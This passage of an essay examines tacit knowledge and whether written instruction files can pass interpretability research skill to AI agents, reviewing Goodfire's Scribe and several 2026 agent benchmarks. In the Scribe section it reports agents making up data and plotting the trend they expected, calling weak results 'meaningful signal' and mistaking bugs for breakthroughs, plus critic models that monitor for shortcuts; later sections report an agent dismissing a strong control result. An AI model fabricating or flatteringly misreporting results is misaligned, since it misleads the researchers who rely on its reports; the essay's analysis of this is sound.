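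Philosophers still dispute this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, the difficulty recurs because a person can grasp a fact in the right way or the wrong way, and something has to explain how they grasp it in the right way. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms explain this. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that such mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilled action.

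Settling whether know-how consists of facts would make little difference to someone writing an instruction file. Stanley and Williamson accept that somebody can watch a cyclist, know that this is a way to ride, and still be unable to ride. Their explanation is that the cyclist grasps this fact in a practical way and the onlooker does not. So even if know-how consists of facts, stating them may not pass it on.

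### The cost of writing it down

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) raised the simpler possibility that most unwritten knowledge stays unwritten because nobody has found the benefits of writing it down worth the costs. According to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they set aside knowledge that nobody could articulate as "not very interesting" and concentrated on what people could articulate but hadn't.

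Cowan and colleagues also thought that observers often mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. A group may know its reference works so well that nobody opens them, so its members seem to a visitor to act on intuition. Cowan and colleagues called this a displaced codebook, where a codebook is any agreed source that fixes what the group's terms and procedures mean. Interpretability researchers who reason about the residual stream without looking anything up may appear intuitive, but published papers explain it, so an agent that has read those papers already has this part of the craft.

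People can work together for years without a codebook as long as they agree. Disputes make them want a written standard, as when one Dutch team had to agree on what would count as a failed replication.

Writing the codebook takes more than typing, because people first need shared concepts and a shared vocabulary. Cowan's 2001 study of expert systems describes a firm that processed gold, silver and platinum. More than half of its orders were unique, and each needed its own plan of machines and steps. Around 1992 the firm turned its planners' explanations into several thousand if-then rules. One rule was that if the thickness of a piece decreases by 10%, its length increases by 10%. The system worked, and its plans closely resembled the planners' own. But the developers had to arrange the rules in levels to keep the search manageable, so the program used a different method from the planners,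 and the knowledge written down was partly new. The task suited an expert system because it had a fixed goal and known steps, like patching every component of a network in turn. Cowan found that expert systems captured other kinds of expertise only in part, or practically not at all.

Kimble raises several objections to the economists' approach. A codebook needs readers who understand it, and if another codebook has to explain the first, Ryle's regress returns. Official descriptions can also displace practices they omit. Xerox's early knowledge-management efforts concentrated on how the company thought employees should work and ignored what employees had learned on the job, which later turned out to be vital. Finally, keeping the codebook up to date can become very expensive when the practice keeps changing.

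AI agents read ordinary prose, so researchers don't have to invent a formal language, and one file can guide thousands of runs. If the main obstacle was the effort required, interpretability researchers now have good reason to write down much more than they used to. Keeping what they write up to date is still a problem in a young field, where standards such as Nanda's can change within a few years.

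### Five reasons why a detail stays unwritten

In his paper on the sapphire measurements, Collins sorts unwritten knowledge by what has kept it unwritten, a classification that is more useful to someone drafting a file. He distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact. The interpretability examples here are not his.

| Kind | Why nobody has written it down | Example in interpretability |
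|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps the trick secret, or the journal lacks space | The values of λ that gave useless features before the published one |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables | "We switched off the head", without the value that replaced its output |
| Ostensive | Pointing or demonstrating conveys it, but words and pictures do not | How neat a plot can be before it becomes suspicious |
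| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | A marker that the team's software adds to the start of every prompt |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People can do it but do not know how they do it | Seeing what twenty passages have in common |

Concealed knowledge is the easiest kind to write down, because an instruction file has no page limit and a laboratory that runs its own agents has no reason to hide its failed settings from them.

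Mismatched salience is harder to put into words because the expert doesn't know what the learner needs to hear. Someone who always replaces an attention head's output with an average, as Wang and colleagues did, may not think to warn a reader who would set it to zero. Collins's remedy is for the expert and learner to watch each other work. Someone writing a file for an agent can similarly watch the agent, find where it goes wrong and add a line to the file. This works for mistakes the writer can see. If the agent sets the output to zero and gets a plausible circuit, the writer may never learn that the file needs a warning.

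Collins's example of ostensive knowledge was the care taken in clamping the thread. The Russians had described the clamp in print, but there is no exact language for degrees of care. Some judgements about plots are similarly hard to put into words. Suppose a new researcher plots a model's activations for true and false sentences, and the points form two perfectly separate clouds. A supervisor who has seen many such plots points at it and calls it too good. Perhaps every false sentence contains the word "not", and the separation reflects only that word. It is easy to write down the advice to match the wording of the two sets, but hard to specify how clean a separation should raise suspicion. After seeing a dozen plots with the supervisor's verdicts, the newcomer begins to recognise suspicious ones unaided.

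The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that much of a scientist's competence comes from shared examples of this type, and that rules cannot replace them. Since many models can read images, an agent's instruction file could come with a folder of plots, each with a verdict. This would record the knowledge without anyone having to state it as a rule. The folder may not cover a new case, though, whereas a supervisor can answer a question about it.

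Unrecognised knowledge seems impossible to write down on purpose, since nobody knows it is there. Early laser builders who copied a working design got the short lead without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, because nobody knew anything about the lead. The copying still worked, and interpretability researchers have an unusually good way to copy, because a team's code contains its habits, including those the team has never noticed. An agent that starts from the team's code gets the marker at the start of every prompt without anyone mentioning it, whereas an agent that starts from the published paper may not. But code does not record what a researcher looked at before deciding which experiment to run.

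Collins found no transfer of the last kind between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the language of science. His standard example of this kind is speaking one's native language, which he thinks people can learn only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models learned to write fluent English from text, without anyone giving them its rules. Machines have therefore acquired at least one ability in the category that looks hardest to write down.

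### Knowledge that belongs to a community

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins classified tacit knowledge again, by how strongly it resists being made explicit. He distinguished three kinds, which Taber reviews in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013). Relational tacit knowledge, the weak form, is what people could state with more effort but haven't because of how they relate to each other. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge is the strong form, and Collins locates it in society and not in any one person.

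Most of what the Glasgow team learned is relational knowledge. Taber thinks this kind doesn't belong in the scheme, since the knowledge is explicit for the person who has it and missing for the person who doesn't. That seems right for a trick someone keeps secret, but less so for a habit whose importance nobody has noticed. In either case, people may eventually be able to write the knowledge down with more effort.

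The somatic kind hardly matters in interpretability, where experiments run on computers rather than by hand. Collins does not think it limits machines even in the laboratory. Skilled typists slow down if they think about the keys, but he attributes this to human beings rather than to typing itself, which a machine can do in its own way. The laser and sapphire cases therefore apply only partly to interpretability. An interpretability researcher can also fail to mention a decisive detail, but once someone has identified it, the reader usually doesn't need manual skill to use it.

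Collins thinks that machines will not acquire collective tacit knowledge for the foreseeable future. He separates actions that people can perform by repeating the same movements, such as a salute, from actions whose form has to change with the social setting, such as a greeting. The same greeting can come across as a joke or an insult in the wrong company. In interpretability, patching every attention head in turn is like a salute. Deciding whether a result is convincing is closer to a greeting, because it depends on what other researchers already believe, which errors they have recently learned to watch for and what they now find trivial. Taber doubts that such knowledge must stay tacit. He argues that if people can pick up the cues that tell them what is appropriate, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine.

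### Language models and the talk of experts

According to Collins, people acquire collective knowledge by socialisation, meaning immersion in a group until its ways become their own. This begins in the family, where children learn to speak and to tell truth from falsehood, continues at school and ends in specialist training. A language model starts at the stage partway through school when children learn from written text, and it reads everything. Families and research groups limit what a newcomer hears, which Collins considers essential. He imagines a baby who could miraculously read but had only the internet to learn from, and doubts that it would ever form a stable picture of the world.

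Even so, he thinks neural networks come much closer to socialisation than the expert systems he once criticised. He also argues that "language contains practice": someone who spends long enough in conversation with a group can learn to talk like its members, and pass for one in a test, without ever doing the practical work. He calls this interactional expertise, and he spent 45 years acquiring it among gravitational-wave physicists. He concedes a lot here, because models handle language well and his argument makes language the main route to a community's knowledge. Whether models get the right language is still disputed.

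*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that experts form their judgements mostly in conversation within small groups. Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One of them called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as a fringe paper and left it alone. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors tended to cite each other, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity, a genre whose time had passed. Collins and Thorne regard these criteria as almost entirely tacit. They can imagine an index of self-citation, but they don't know where anyone would set the threshold.

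Some of these criteria look less tacit than Collins and Thorne suggest. An agent can look up an author's record, and they admit that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources alone. They reply that such statistics would exclude every radical idea from the start. The physicists' own criteria come close to doing the same, and one physicist acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". But Collins and Thorne say the physicists can make exceptions. For example, the physicists gave some attention to a claim by Joe Weber, who had earned respect in the field, that an older type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone believed.

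Collins and Thorne also claim, more broadly, that language models seem to become cleverer because the human writing they draw on changes or because people correct them by hand. They cite an altered version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and models solved a year or so later. Results in mathematics count against this explanation. In July 2026 mathematicians learned that someone had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old conjecture about when polynomial maps can be reversed. No existing text contained that answer for the model to absorb. But as Chuma and colleagues note, a short calculation confirms the counterexample, so nobody had to judge whether it was convincing. It therefore doesn't count against the claim about judgements that form in conversation, which is the claim relevant to interpretability.

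The opposing view is that language models already contain a good deal of collective knowledge. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, describes them as a form of collective human knowledge that people draw out through dialogue. She bases this partly on her own extended conversations with ChatGPT-4, but those conversations cannot show how much of any specialist practice a model has picked up. A better argument for the same view is that people reveal more of their practice in writing than they set out to describe. Code comments show what programmers worried about, and arguments under a forum post show which objections researchers take seriously. A model trained on this material can learn regularities that no author stated.

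Interpretability probably suits such learning. Much of its informal discussion happens in writing, and researchers such as Olah and Jermyn have published notes that might have remained conversation in other fields. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of talk, and a laboratory could give its agents years of such messages. Collins and Thorne would answer that an agent also needs the apprenticeship that comes before a specialism, in which a newcomer hears things in a certain order and from people who have reason to correct them. An agent that reads the whole archive at once sees corrections to mistakes it has not made. Letting it attempt the work and learn from expert verdicts would be closer to what Collins means by socialisation, but only experiments can show how much judgement it would acquire.

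## How well do AI agents do interpretability experiments today?

In October 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described several months of work with its own agent, code-named Scribe. In 2026 several research groups ran controlled tests of such agents and found some of the faults Goodfire had reported.

### Goodfire's experience with Scribe

According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, developers design most agents to write software, partly because there is far more public material on building software than on running good experiments. The biggest improvement came from giving the agent a live code notebook. The notebook keeps a large model in memory after the agent loads it, so the agent can fix a small error and rerun one cell instead of the whole program.

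In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe some example code, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". One feature it found is active on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2. So the agent could reach a result that experts had thought worth publishing, although this would be less impressive if Scribe's language model had been trained on the paper. In other runs, Scribe steered an image generator using the difference between smiling and frowning faces, and looked for the neurons GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi.

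Scribe had more trouble deciding when an experiment was finished and whether to believe the result. An agent that writes software can revise its code until the tests pass, but research has no such check. Goodfire asks when an agent should accept a null result rather than try a few more strategies, and how much it should doubt a result that looks too good to be true. It calls these skills "impossible to quantify or to precisely describe in general terms". Nanda's two-day limit for giving up on a project is one attempt to quantify them.

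Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism. Some took shortcuts, such as making up data when they could not download a dataset and plotting the trend they expected to see. Others described poor results favourably, such as by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. If half the cases are positive, flipping a coin also gets about 0.5. Agents also mistook bugs for breakthroughs and reported 100% accuracy without investigating what had gone wrong.

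In response, Goodfire added critics, which are other models that look for faults in the agent's work. One kind reviews an experiment afterwards, and another monitors it live and intervenes when it detects a shortcut. Researchers can also discuss a session with a model from another developer, and in one such discussion GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors the critics catch or miss.

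Critics cannot supply information that nobody has given them. A programmer adding a feature can usually learn enough from the current code, but an experiment may depend on a discussion in a chat, on ideas the team tried and dropped long ago, or on impressions from weeks of talking to collaborators. Goodfire thought that even the best AGENTS.md file could not replace the ability to keep learning throughout a project.

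People also have to check what the agents produce, which Goodfire calls the main bottleneck. Unchecked results accumulate as "validation debt". Goodfire considers this debt shallow in research, because an unread result does not stop anyone from working on a related question, whereas unread code can leave a team with a program that no one understands. This seems right only if nobody builds on the unread result. But Goodfire also recommends starting several follow-up experiments in parallel right after a first success, and if a bug produced that success, all of them inherit it.

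Goodfire has since begun selling a research agent, Silico, for $1,000 a month. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer and a co-author of the 2025 account, discussed Silico in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that Goodfire's researchers had written their research taste into every skill and prompt, and that users noticed this more than any other difference from general-purpose agents. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier account, since people may be able to write down many particular judgements without being able to describe judgement in general. But the claim about users is a seller's report of what customers say. Balsam also advises researchers to get better at telling signal from noise and knowing when to push back on an agent, so he evidently expects that they will still need to do both.

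### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do one common job, finding the SAE feature that best represents a given concept. The agents worked on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google with a public set of SAEs. The benchmark's 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, such as cats, Portuguese, tax filing and weather forecasts (three concepts appear at two layers). Each SAE has 131,072 features.

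The agent writes its own test texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool that either lists the features that respond most strongly or measures features the agent specifies. Within a one-hour limit, the agent decides how many texts to write and when to stop, and then submits a single feature. Tan and colleagues compare this feature with a reference feature, which they call the expert, on texts and prompts the agent has not seen.

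They compute three scores. The first asks how prominent the feature is among all 131,072 when the model reads texts that express the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ)

where *r* is the average position of the agent's feature and *r*ₑ that of the expert's. The expert therefore gets exactly 100. The second score asks whether the feature separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't:

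Activation = 100 × max(0, 2*A* − 1)

Here *A* is the chance that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen text of the first kind than on one of the second, with ties counting half. A feature that separates them perfectly scores 100 and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The third score comes from steering Gemma with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary requests:

Steering = 100 × max(0, *T* − *T*₀) / 4

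*T* is another language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept shows in the answers. *T*₀ is the rating without steering, or with a random direction of the same size, whichever is higher. The overall score is the average of the three.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
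| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

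The best agents come close to the expert at distinguishing a concept from related ones, but the best agent score on steering is little more than half the expert's. Neither this benchmark nor the other studies below covered Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, because among the four models for which Tan and colleagues had a general capability score, the more capable ones tended to do better overall. However, four models is a very small sample, and the relation was weaker for steering.

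More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per task and came first, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh.

### Cat and Portuguese

In the "Cat" task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was very active on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill. On that sentence alone it looked slightly better than the expert's. Opus 5 then wrote texts that contained the letters "cat" but no cats:

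| Text | Feature 19127 | Feature 62610 (expert) |
|---|---|---|
| My cat sleeps on the windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| Copycat killer | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| Catalytic converter | 24.54 | 0.00 |

The first feature responds to a string of letters. Opus 5 also tried a third feature, which was very active on twitching whiskers and pouncing (43.83) but much less active on purring and tortoiseshell markings (5.49, compared with 45.92 for the expert's feature). It rejected the first and third features and submitted the expert's without knowing it was the expert's. This is good experimental work, like the researchers' choice of contrasting inputs for GPT-2. But this may have been one of the easier tasks, since every agent got the same steering score on it.

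The same agent did much worse on "Portuguese". It wrote a short passage in Portuguese about going to the bakery, with Spanish and English translations. The translations are sensible controls because they change the language but keep the topic. The feature it then submitted had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese passage, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Opus 5 chose this feature even though it was more active on the English passage than on the Portuguese one.

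The feature then failed in the evaluation. It did not respond to two of the eight Portuguese sentences. The benchmark ranks an inactive feature last, at 131,072, so those two sentences alone pushed its average rank past 32,000, compared with 13 for the expert's feature. It scored 0.08 on rank, 41.7 on activation and 0 on steering, where Gemma kept answering in English. Kimi K3 wrote nearly the same controls for a passage about a market, but it found the expert's feature and scored 95 overall. That feature activated at 26.33 on Portuguese, 1.80 on Spanish and 0 on English.

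Opus 5 had followed a sound procedure but misread the result. An instruction file that told it to test candidates on translations would not have helped, because Opus 5 had already done that. Adding a rule such as "Reject any feature that is more active on a control than on the target" might have helped, since applying it only required comparing 4.50 with 3.81, which takes no special intuition.

But the rule would also have rejected the expert's feature. GPT-5.6 Sol measured that feature's activation at 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language, compared with 20.96 on a Portuguese passage. Sol chose a feature that activated more weakly but stayed at zero on the English paragraph. It separated the benchmark's texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0), but its average rank was 643rd, so it scored only 4 out of 100 for rank and 64 overall.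 Sol's choice seems defensible, because it had found a real fault in the expert's feature that the benchmark's controls missed. Whether the rule is good depends on what the feature is for. Someone monitoring a model for Portuguese output would want to avoid false alarms from English text, but someone who only wants to steer the model might not care.

GLM-5.2 made a mistake more like Opus 5's in a task on patients' symptoms. It wrote a control describing a healthy accountant's medical history with no symptoms. It measured a strong response of 70.25 to this control but dismissed it in its report as negligible. When Tan and colleagues steered with the feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma began to describe a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes. They say agents frequently misread measurements, but they give examples rather than a count.

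### How far behind the expert are they?

The 20-point gap in the overall score overstates the agents' weakness in some ways. The expert scores 100 for rank by definition. Tan and colleagues also used the evaluation texts to help choose most of the expert features, which gave the expert an advantage on activation too.

The steering comparison is fairer, because it uses separate requests. But the agents' tool only measured activations, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. The low scores therefore show that features chosen by activation often fail to steer, which is also a familiar problem for human researchers. They are not evidence that agents are bad at causal experiments. In the task on property listings, two features chosen by agents outscored the expert's on steering, with 90 and 94 against 39, although they also made a third and a half of Gemma's answers,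 respectively, broken or repetitive.

In other tasks the agents clearly chose badly. Opus 5 tested the expert's feature and then submitted a different one in 27 of its 60 runs. In 13 of the tasks, each agent chose a different feature from the expert's at least once, and each agent's alternatives averaged only 10 to 20 on steering. Agents also often changed their choice when they repeated a task. Grok 4.6 chose the same feature in all three runs on only 35% of the tasks. If someone had picked its best run for each task afterwards, its steering score would have risen from 31.5 to 46.0, closing more than half the gap. Goodfire recommends running several agents on the same question because one useful insight makes up for the rest. These figures support that advice, provided somebody can recognise the best run.

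### Describing what a feature does

An agent that has found a feature still has to describe what activates it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that starts with an ordinary one-step description and tries to improve it. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar ones that should not. It measures the activations, checks where the description failed, and revises it up to four times. The system then ranks the original description and the revisions using seven metrics.

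One feature had the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent corrected this, as a careful researcher would, by working out that the feature responded to informal French. All four revisions mentioned this.

The overall result is less convincing, because each original description was compared with four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, which is well below that figure, and for 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which are close to it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take these results as a consistent improvement. All three models were also old by 2026, and the Claude figure is based on only 60 features.

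Their system does better at discovery. Given groups of prompts, it looks for units more active on one group than on the others. In a model that OpenAI researchers had trained to have very few connections, it recovered neurons that those researchers had identified by hand.

### Explaining a circuit

Automated patching finds the parts of a circuit, but the researcher still has to work out what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether agents could take over this step. They needed circuits whose true explanation was known, so they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made from short programs. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Retraining made the weights look more natural while each part kept the job the program gave it. Khan and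 colleagues left out the circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" because agents might remember the published answer, a danger that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines.

Their agent, HyVE, works through the components one by one. For each one, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, plans an intervention that could refute the proposal, and writes and runs the code. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, with up to three attempts in all. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five types and describes what the whole circuit does.

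| Model behind HyVE | Component type correct | Task described correctly | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

Always guessing the most common type would get 44%. The three larger models almost always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had trouble testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. A typical bug was miscounting positions because the software adds a marker at the start of the text. Better tools or a few lines in a file could fix many of these bugs. Weak test plans look harder to fix that way. In one case, the agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words, then planned a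 test that did not check that part of the claim.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and two partly, and it recognised redundant components similar to the backup heads in GPT-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong. When the answer was visible in a component's output, it tended to conclude that the component caused the answer. So good performance on small circuits with known solutions may not carry over to natural ones.

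Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, then received the same information as HyVE on 31 tasks, but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It ran on the same Claude model and described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A supervisor who saw only the final answers could not have told which ones were based on an experiment.

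It may be rational for an agent to guess how a model works from its behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that tools for looking inside a model, such as a second model trained to answer questions about its activations, have not clearly helped agents more than questioning the model directly. But an explanation based on behaviour alone would miss hidden deception.

### Whole studies

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, went further and built a system that chooses hypotheses, runs the experiments, checks them and revises, using a library of 32 interpretability methods. In one study, with Claude Opus 4.7, it investigated how a small language model keeps facts apart from other people's beliefs. If James wrongly thinks that a match is in Los Angeles, the model should be able to say both where the match is and where James thinks it is. Mechanist found an attention head that mattered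 for questions about what someone believes. Setting the head's output to zero cut accuracy on these questions from 86% to 34% and barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, while disabling random heads did little. These controls are competent, but a careful reviewer would also want to see the effect of replacing the head's output with average values instead of zeros, as in the study of "John gave a drink to".

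To measure reliability, Wang, Fang and colleagues gave Mechanist claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers themselves, and asked it to test the claims. Three human experts graded the work on its data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92%, and was weakest on experimental design. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. Both did worse on claims about safety, where Mechanist scored 67% and Claude Code 48%. Two language models graded the same work and also scored Mechanist higher, but by smaller margins. The developers think this is because the human experts were better at noticing subtle errors in method.

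These grades come from the team that built the system, and they depend more on careful work than on correct conclusions. Mechanist also has the library of methods, a separate agent that checks results, and the chance to revise, while Claude Code started with none of these, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

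## Do written instructions make research agents better?

To test whether written methods like those in Mechanist's library help an agent, researchers have to give it the same tasks with and without them. They have done this for many kinds of work, but the largest benchmark has no category for interpretability. Interpretability does have instruction files, which show how much of the craft people have already written down.

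### Inside an interpretability file

Orchestra Research's *TransformerLens* is an instruction file for a software library of the same name, which Neel Nanda created for reading and changing a model's activations. Most of the file is code that an agent can copy.

| Type of content | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Library calls | Loading a model, storing its activations, the name of each type of activation |
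| Workflows | Activation patching, the circuit for "Mary gave a bottle to", finding induction heads |
| Warnings | Leftover interventions, words that split into several tokens, a skipped normalisation step, running out of memory |
| Judgement | Choose inputs that "differ minimally", choose a metric that captures the difference, validate the result |

The warnings contain lessons that people usually learn from mistakes. For instance, "Tim" is one token but "Neel" is two, a problem similar to the one with years that GPT-2 stores as single tokens.

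The advice on judgement takes up a few lines of checklist, and the file's own examples show how much the agent still has to work out for itself. In the patching example, the contrasting prompt replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The code patches one position at a time, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. If the contrasting prompt is longer, the code still runs but compares the wrong words. The checklist has no step for checking the alignment, so the warning about tokens helps only if the agent sees that it applies here.

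The second workflow repeats the analysis by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Its checklist names the types of attention head to look for, which is no help with a circuit that nobody has analysed. A comment in the code also wrongly suggests that backup heads will be among the largest contributors, when they are almost idle in a normal run.

The third workflow contains a subtler mistake. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "blue" followed "red" earlier in a text, then at the next "red" an induction head attends to "blue" and makes it more likely to come next. The file tests for these heads with a sequence of only three tokens, equivalent to "red blue red", and scores each head by how strongly it attends from the last token to the middle one. But the middle token is also immediately before the last, so a head that always attends to the preceding token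 scores just as well. GPT-2 small has heads of both types, and a longer sequence would separate them. An agent that copies the code will get a list of five heads, with no error message to alert it to the problem.

All three workflows run on a single example. The file has no advice on how many prompts to use, how large an effect should be to be credible, when to give up, or whether a behaviour is worth analysing. It links to papers, tutorials and a 200-hour course, and an agent that identified these gaps could find some of the missing advice there.

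Many other instruction files have similar gaps. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 238 files from popular software projects. About 49% had step-by-step instructions, but only 13% had a checklist for validating results and 9% had a decision tree for choosing between approaches. An automated check found that 94% had nothing to discourage an agent from making excuses to skip a required step, and 77% gave it no way to ask a human. The paper took its list of faults from online guides to writing these files, and most of the faults are omissions, so a short file would get a poor grade even if it worked well. The study did not test whether agents do worse with files that have these faults.

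### The same agent with and without files

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on agents directly, using tasks collected from people who do the work. Each task has its own data, an instruction written by a person, and an automatic test that the agent's answer passes or fails. The instruction files must describe how to handle a class of problems and must not contain the solution to the task itself.

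The first version, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its actions). Agents worked without files, with files written by people, or with files they wrote themselves before starting. Over 7,308 runs, the human-written files raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while the agents' own files lowered it by 1.3 points.

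Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The score on a task that involved counting coins in a Mario game rose from 2.9% to 88.6%, but scores fell on 16 of the 84 tasks. They fell by 39.3 points on a task that involved merging taxonomies and by 11.4 on one that involved finding the orbital period of an exoplanet. Li and colleagues suspect that the files contained conflicting advice or added complexity to tasks that the models could already do.

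In June 2026 the developers released a revised version. According to the announcement, which onusoz (2026) reposted, they had gone through every task with several AI laboratories to remove errors. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts 79 tasks in common with an earlier set of 86, and some of those had changed too, so the scores are not directly comparable. The average gain was nearly the same anyway. With 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, files raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, or 16.6 points. The gains by field moved much more:

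| Field | Gain in first version (points) | Gain in revised version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 51.9 | No separate category |
| Manufacturing | 41.9 | No separate category |
| Cybersecurity | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Natural science | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Office work | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| Media | 13.9 | 24.1 |
| Mathematics | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| Software | 4.5 | 11.6 |

The revised categories contain between 5 and 16 tasks each, so a few tasks can change a field's position in the ordering. The ordering is still informative. Mathematics and software are at or near the bottom in both versions, and Li and colleagues attribute this to models already knowing these fields well from training. Interpretability is mostly programming, but it is a small field with few public examples, so it could be at either end of the ordering.

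A strong agent has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report the share of the remaining failures that the files removed:

*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the pass rate without files and *p*₁ the rate with them. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 went from 51.5% to 67.3%, which gives a *g* of about 33%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 45.7% to 54.1%, for a *g* of only about 15%. So the difference in benefit isn't only a matter of how much room an agent had.

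Better models still benefit from the files. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate set of runs updated in November, shows gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten models, including recent ones such as Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3.

In the revised version, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with files they had written themselves than with no files. Some agents never found their own files when solving the task. Writing the files also took effort away from the task, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. An agent that writes a file before trying a task can only write down what it already knows, so the result is weak evidence about files that an agent revises after making mistakes.

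In the first version, the most exhaustive files lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points, while files that were detailed but not exhaustive raised it by 18.8. This is evidence against putting a whole craft into one long document, but it is weak, because the figure for exhaustive files comes from only 140 runs and different tasks had different files.

Li and colleagues didn't compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length, so they cannot rule out that extra text of any kind helps a little. A bigger limitation for interpretability is that every task has an automatic test. They found that files helped most when success depended on concrete steps, constraints and details that the test checked, which are the easiest parts of a practice to write down. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a file can teach an agent to doubt a result when no test exists.

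### Files the agent has to find

The benchmark also gives each agent files that suit its task, which rarely happens outside a benchmark. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* describes tests in which agents had to search a collection of 34,000 public files instead. The gain shrank as conditions became more realistic, and in the hardest conditions the pass rate was close to that of agents with no files. Rewriting the files to suit the task recovered much of the loss if the agent had found reasonably good ones.

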